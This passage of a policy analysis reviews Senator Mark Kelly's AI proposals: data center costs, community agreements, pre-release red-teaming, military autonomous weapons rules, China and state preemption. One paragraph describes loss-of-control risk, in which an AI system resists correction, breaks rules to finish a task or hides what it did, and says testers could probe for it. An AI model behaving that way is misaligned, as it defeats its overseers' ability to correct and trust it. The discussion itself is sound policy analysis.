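Congress has tried to go further with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state utility commissions to consider a strategy for making data centers pay their own way, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026). The committee approved the bill 52 to 0, and the full House passed it 417 to 3, according to Hale's *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026). But a commission could consider such a strategy and reject it. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the bill in the Senate on 17 September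 because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

In October, Republican senator Mike Lee of Utah co-authored a bipartisan bill that would require data center developers to cover their energy costs, according to KSL's *This bill would make data centers pay their own way for power* (2026). Fair cost sharing may be the least partisan idea in Kelly's roadmap, though Congress is divided over how far to mandate it.

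### Giving communities a say

In 2026, Kelly previewed his own data center bill at the American AI Festival, held by the organization Seed AI. Under the bill, developers and communities would meet at the start of a project to assess its effects on energy, water, infrastructure and jobs. Developers would then commit to benefits such as local hiring, paying for infrastructure and keeping utility rates low. The framework includes public input, clear timelines and enforceable agreements, according to *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation to Bring Communities in*, from Kelly's office. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that Kelly had introduced the bill.

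In the preview, Kelly did not explain who would sign for a community whose residents disagree, or whether a developer could build anyway if the talks failed. A developer's promise of low rates would be hard to enforce because developers do not set rates. A court or regulator could more easily check a promise to pay for specific equipment.

Two city council votes in Arizona reinforced Kelly's belief that tech companies must change their approach to avoid a wider revolt, according to Quartz. Tucson's council rejected a data center called Project Blue in August 2025. That December, the council of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, unanimously refused to rezone land for an AI data center, despite pressure from the tech industry and former Arizona senator Kyrsten Sinema (Plautz, 2025, *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push*).

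Project Blue, however, continued after its rejection. Deseret News (2026) reported that Pima County approved the land sale and rezoning. The state's utility regulator voted 4 to 1 to let Tucson Electric Power supply the site. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that a county supervisor who backed the project wanted the developer, Beale Infrastructure, to formalize its commitments on air cooling, renewable energy and workforce development funding before the sale closed. Beale was willing to do so as far as state law allowed.

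These are much like the commitments Kelly wants, and Pima County had leverage to ask for them because it was selling the land. A town where the developer already has suitable land and zoning would have far less leverage, so a federal requirement would make the most difference there.

### Would the conditions slow construction?

The main objection to proposals like Kelly's is that extra costs and conditions could delay data centers or push them abroad. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, makes this case against two other Democratic plans, including one from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia.

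Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July 2026, would restrict bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. AI data centers would lose it unless they earned a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a certification program for green buildings. Operators would also have to report their energy and water use to the states, and federal agencies could fine those that didn't comply, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future*, published by Warner's office.

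This is much more precise than Kelly's recommendation on reporting. But new data centers could wait until 180 days before they start operating to file their estimates, when construction would usually be well under way. That is too late to help a town decide whether to allow one, whereas Kelly wants the talks to happen at the beginning.

Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's tax change would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. Much of the revenue would come from companies paying tax earlier rather than paying more. Such a small effect on the economy makes the warning about investment moving overseas less alarming, at least for this bill, but Lautz and colleagues did not estimate the effect of Kelly's proposals.

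Charging a data center for equipment built to serve it is also different from taxing it. The charge might make some projects unprofitable, but only those that relied on other customers to cover part of their costs. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, some of the largest operators are willing to pay for grid upgrades to get a reliable supply. Their willingness suggests that many projects could afford the expense.

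Delay is a more serious concern, because negotiating with every community takes time. Kelly argues that skipping the negotiation takes longer. "If you want to build faster, you've got to talk to the local community," he said at the festival. The Chandler case supports his argument, since a developer there lost its project. Project Blue is weaker evidence because it moved ahead without Tucson's approval, although opponents then sued the county, accusing it of hiding the project's true purpose.

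Local anger can also change the rules for later projects. According to *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona's new Democratic trifecta* (Priest, 2026), a backlash against data centers helped Arizona Democrats win historic victories in November 2026. The party will control the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature, where regulating data centers could cause early friction.

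The effect of Kelly's bill would depend a lot on its deadlines. A firm time limit on negotiations would reassure developers, but if they could build once it expired, they would have little reason to offer a community much during the talks.

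## Safety testing, military AI, China and state AI laws

The roadmap's last substantive chapter is two pages on public trust. Kelly cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust AI, and he warns that people will adopt it more slowly if companies treat safety as an afterthought.

### Testing before release

Kelly's main safety proposal is rigorous testing of new models before their release, to find out how people could misuse them. He writes that one approach is to require red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or fail. "Trusted entities" such as national laboratories and public safety agencies would do the testing, possibly with money from the AI Horizon Fund. The laboratories are a sensible choice for some dangers because their weapons scientists can tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, which a private tester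 without access to classified information might not know.

Kelly does not say which models would need testing, how long it could take or what would happen to a model that failed. The last question matters most because if failure blocked a model's release, the government would in effect be licensing AI models, and Congress would have to decide what counts as a pass. If the developer could release the model anyway, the tests would only produce information.

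He also wants companies and lawmakers to keep monitoring models for harm after release. He leaves open how to use AI on the battlefield, how to protect children, how to prevent crime, how to protect elections and democracy, who is accountable when AI causes real harm, and how governments should respond to serious incidents.

The dangers he describes in most detail are fraud and harm to teenagers' mental health. His sources include an FBI warning about criminals using generative AI and a New York Times story about a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT. He does not discuss the possibility that humans could lose control of AI systems, for example because a system pursues an unintended goal and resists correction.

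That omission affects what testers would look for, and a model could do well on tests for misuse but badly on tests for loss of control. To test for misuse, a red team might ask a model to help with a crime and see whether it refuses. To test for loss of control, the team might give the model an ordinary task and see whether it breaks rules to finish it or hides what it did.

### Stronger warnings in 2026

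At the Brookings Institution on 11 March 2026, Kelly compared AI to the early years of social media. MeriTalk reported that he did not want "this technology harming young people" and did not want to look back in 20 years and regret that Congress had failed to act. He gave no date for new legislation.

He also told the audience that, by some estimates, 12 million people could be unemployed by 2030 or a couple of years later. He appears to have misread the roadmap's figure for job transitions.

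Later in 2026, Kelly criticized President Trump on Substack for abandoning an executive order on AI after technology executives objected. The order would have set up a voluntary process for government agencies to evaluate some frontier models before release. Kelly thought even that did not go "nearly far enough", according to excerpts his office published in *READ*. Drawing on his time in the Navy and at NASA, he wrote that "when the stakes are high, you do not just hope everything works out". The excerpts are undated, but the piece probably came out shortly before June, when Trump issued an order with a similar voluntary process.

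The June order called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). That month, the administration also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone until July in response. The government can therefore already force a model off the market, at least temporarily. With a testing law, developers could know in advance which tests they must pass and how to appeal, but Kelly has not drafted one.

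"Nobody is steering the ship," Kelly said in a Senate floor speech on 22 September, as quoted in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly* (2026). He cited people in the industry who discuss "catastrophic damage" and the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade". He attacked Trump for calling such fears a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson for saying Congress wasn't qualified to write guardrails.

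In the speech, Kelly warned of dangers well beyond those listed in the roadmap. He urged the Senate to pass the Make AI Work for Americans Act in response, but retraining workers would not stop an AI system from killing people. He does not appear to have asked there for mandatory testing, licensing or any other binding limit on what developers may release.

Kelly has introduced two narrower bills that are closer to the safety chapter. The Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced with Republican senators Rick Scott and Roger Marshall, would direct federal research into how chatbots and voice assistants affect older people, according to *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Study How AI Tools Impact Older Americans*, from his office. The other, introduced with Republican senator Todd Young, concerns foreign theft of American AI. Neither bill would require developers to test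 a model before releasing it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kelly has been much more willing to propose binding rules for the military. A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prompted his proposals. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic, which filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

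At Brookings, Kelly sided with the company on the principle. He called it "a reasonable thing to expect from any contractor" that some uses would be off limits, MeriTalk reported, and said both sides should settle their expectations early in negotiations. But he did not endorse an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. Asked about keeping a human in the loop for offensive systems, he said speed would sometimes force the military "to make exceptions".

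He was already working with colleagues on a response in the next National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense policy bill. A law would apply whichever company supplies the AI, whereas Anthropic's contract terms bind the Pentagon only while it uses Anthropic's models. A law would also leave the decision to elected officials, which should appeal to people who don't want a private company setting limits for the armed forces.

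### Human responsibility for lethal force

Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the Senate on 4 June. It covers military AI, including autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

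The bill defines this as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the circumstances in which the weapon is operating, supervise it, stop it from using force, and ensure that its use complies with US and international law. The definition does not specify who should be punished when something goes wrong. A competing bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

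Kelly's bill would require rigorous training for commanders and operators, with regular checks that they can still identify and engage targets manually. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and give operators enough information to understand the weapons' behavior. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in a central database modeled on aviation safety reporting.

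The strictest provision covers weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify each one before the military could field it, and repeat the tests after any significant software update. A red team would also have to attack each weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming and false signals.

In early tests, the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting platform, correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would have required proof that some lethal systems make no more errors than trained people. Kelly's bill instead relies on the Pentagon's existing reliability standards and on benchmarks that the testing director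 would publish later. The director may struggle to do this work properly because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang notes.

### Objections to the bill

The Trump administration wants fewer restrictions on military AI. On 5 June, the day after Kelly introduced his bill, Trump directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. He also ordered it to update Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main reason to put its principles into law is that a president could no longer change them without Congress.

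A strict rule could lead to deaths in some cases. A ship attacked by a volley of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and the crew could lose the ship if they had to approve every shot. Kelly's bill protects the use of autonomous systems that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of their design.

The bill also contains a much wider exception. Many of the duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirement that operators be able to supervise or stop a weapon applies only "when appropriate given system design". If a company built an attack drone with no radio link, so that an enemy could not jam it, the Pentagon could argue that supervision during the flight is not appropriate for that design. The less control a manufacturer builds in, the less the bill might require, which is close to the opposite of its purpose. The phrase gives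 commanders useful flexibility, but a better version would require a senior official to justify each weapon that operators cannot call back.

Another weakness is that a person can approve a strike without really judging it. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds and ten times as many as it could process before Maven. Careful review is still possible at that pace, since about seven reviewers on duty at all times could give each target ten minutes. But Kelly's bill sets no minimum review time or staffing level, and Just Security criticizes the Senate proposals in general for not explaining how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

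The bills also contain little about AI's role before anyone proposes a strike. During the same war, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed 175 people, most of them young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. They quote the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames people for failing to update a database and others for building a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". The Pentagon had not published its findings by July, and there is no public evidence that an AI error caused the strike.

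If Baker is right, being able to stop the weapon would have helped only if someone had noticed that the information was old. Kelly's requirement to keep targeting records would help investigators afterwards. The bill would also set up an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm. That office could push for better checks on the underlying data, but nothing in that part of the bill is specific to AI.

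### What happened to the amendment

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included Kelly's key phrase in its draft of the defense bill. According to Liang, the committee largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's, though local coverage called the provision Kelly's amendment.

The committee's text is stricter than Kelly's bill in one respect, its limits on domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or monitor and target individuals in the United States. Kelly's bill did not ban domestic surveillance, even though this was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

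The committee also adopted a proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for the Pentagon to study whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills. Kelly argues in his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* that troops need to be able to fight without AI because China and Russia are working to disrupt American AI systems.

The committee approved the defense bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it included his AI provisions, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war in Iran. Those provisions were still in the Senate's version in July. The House version is weaker because it leaves the Pentagon much more discretion over the details, though it would still require the Pentagon to update its directive to cover subjects such as human responsibility and testing.

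Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a single text. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits. Kelly's provision had survived the committee, but there was no clear sign of a final agreement by early December, so it was not yet law.

### China and the AI race

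Kelly wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and he argues that it will lead only with the right framework. "Staying ahead requires more than developing the best algorithms or fastest chips," he writes in the roadmap, adding that it also takes skilled workers, reliable power and a public that accepts the technology. He calls for domestic AI hardware partly to keep American advances away from China.

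This is a reply to people who oppose regulation because they fear it would help China. It is stronger for some rules than others. Rules that win local support for data centers could speed up American development. Security requirements can also help, since a rival that steals a model gets its benefits without the cost of developing it. Kelly's bill with Young would prepare the National Security Agency to detect such attacks early, according to Kelly's office in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

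A few weeks of red-teaming before release might prevent an accident that would set the whole industry back, but it would also delay American products while Chinese developers kept working. Kelly has not said how long a delay he would accept, or whether he would seek an agreement with China on similar tests.

Kelly doubts that the AI race with China matters much to voters, and told Axios in January 2026 that they care more about affordability. This is compatible with his argument about China, which concerns the national interest rather than what people notice in their own lives. It also helps explain why he talks so often about electricity bills and jobs. But losing the race would be just as serious even if the public is indifferent to it, and a popular measure such as cheaper power for households will not necessarily produce better AI.

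### Who should regulate AI

Kelly's safety proposals are all federal, and federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to include a moratorium on state regulation of AI in a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Kelly voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

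The vote is weak evidence of Kelly's wider view, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried again by seeking to attach it to the annual defense bill, but failed. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House also called for legislation.

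Kelly does not appear to have publicly explained his 2025 vote or commented on the later attempts. In the roadmap, he asks for "consistent standards and regulations" on safety but does not say whether they should replace state laws or add to them.

The case for a single national rule is strongest for the testing Kelly proposes. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so 50 different state tests would cost far more than one national test without making the model proportionately safer. Large companies could afford the lawyers, but a start-up might not. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to test for some weapons risks. And if a big state such as California sets the strictest rule, developers may follow it everywhere, so Arizonans would use products governed by a rule that only Californians had a say in.

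The case against overriding state AI laws is that Congress has passed very little AI regulation, so doing this before there is a federal replacement would leave people with less protection, possibly for years. States can also act faster and learn from one another's mistakes. California, for instance, passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. States have also long enforced consumer protection laws, which makes them well placed to deal with a chatbot that harms a child.

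Congress could combine the two approaches by making a federal test the only one required before release, while leaving states free to punish fraud and protect children. It could instead set a national minimum and let states go beyond it, though developers would still face different rules in different states. Either would fit Kelly's roadmap. The moratorium he voted to remove would have restricted the states without creating the federal testing he wants.
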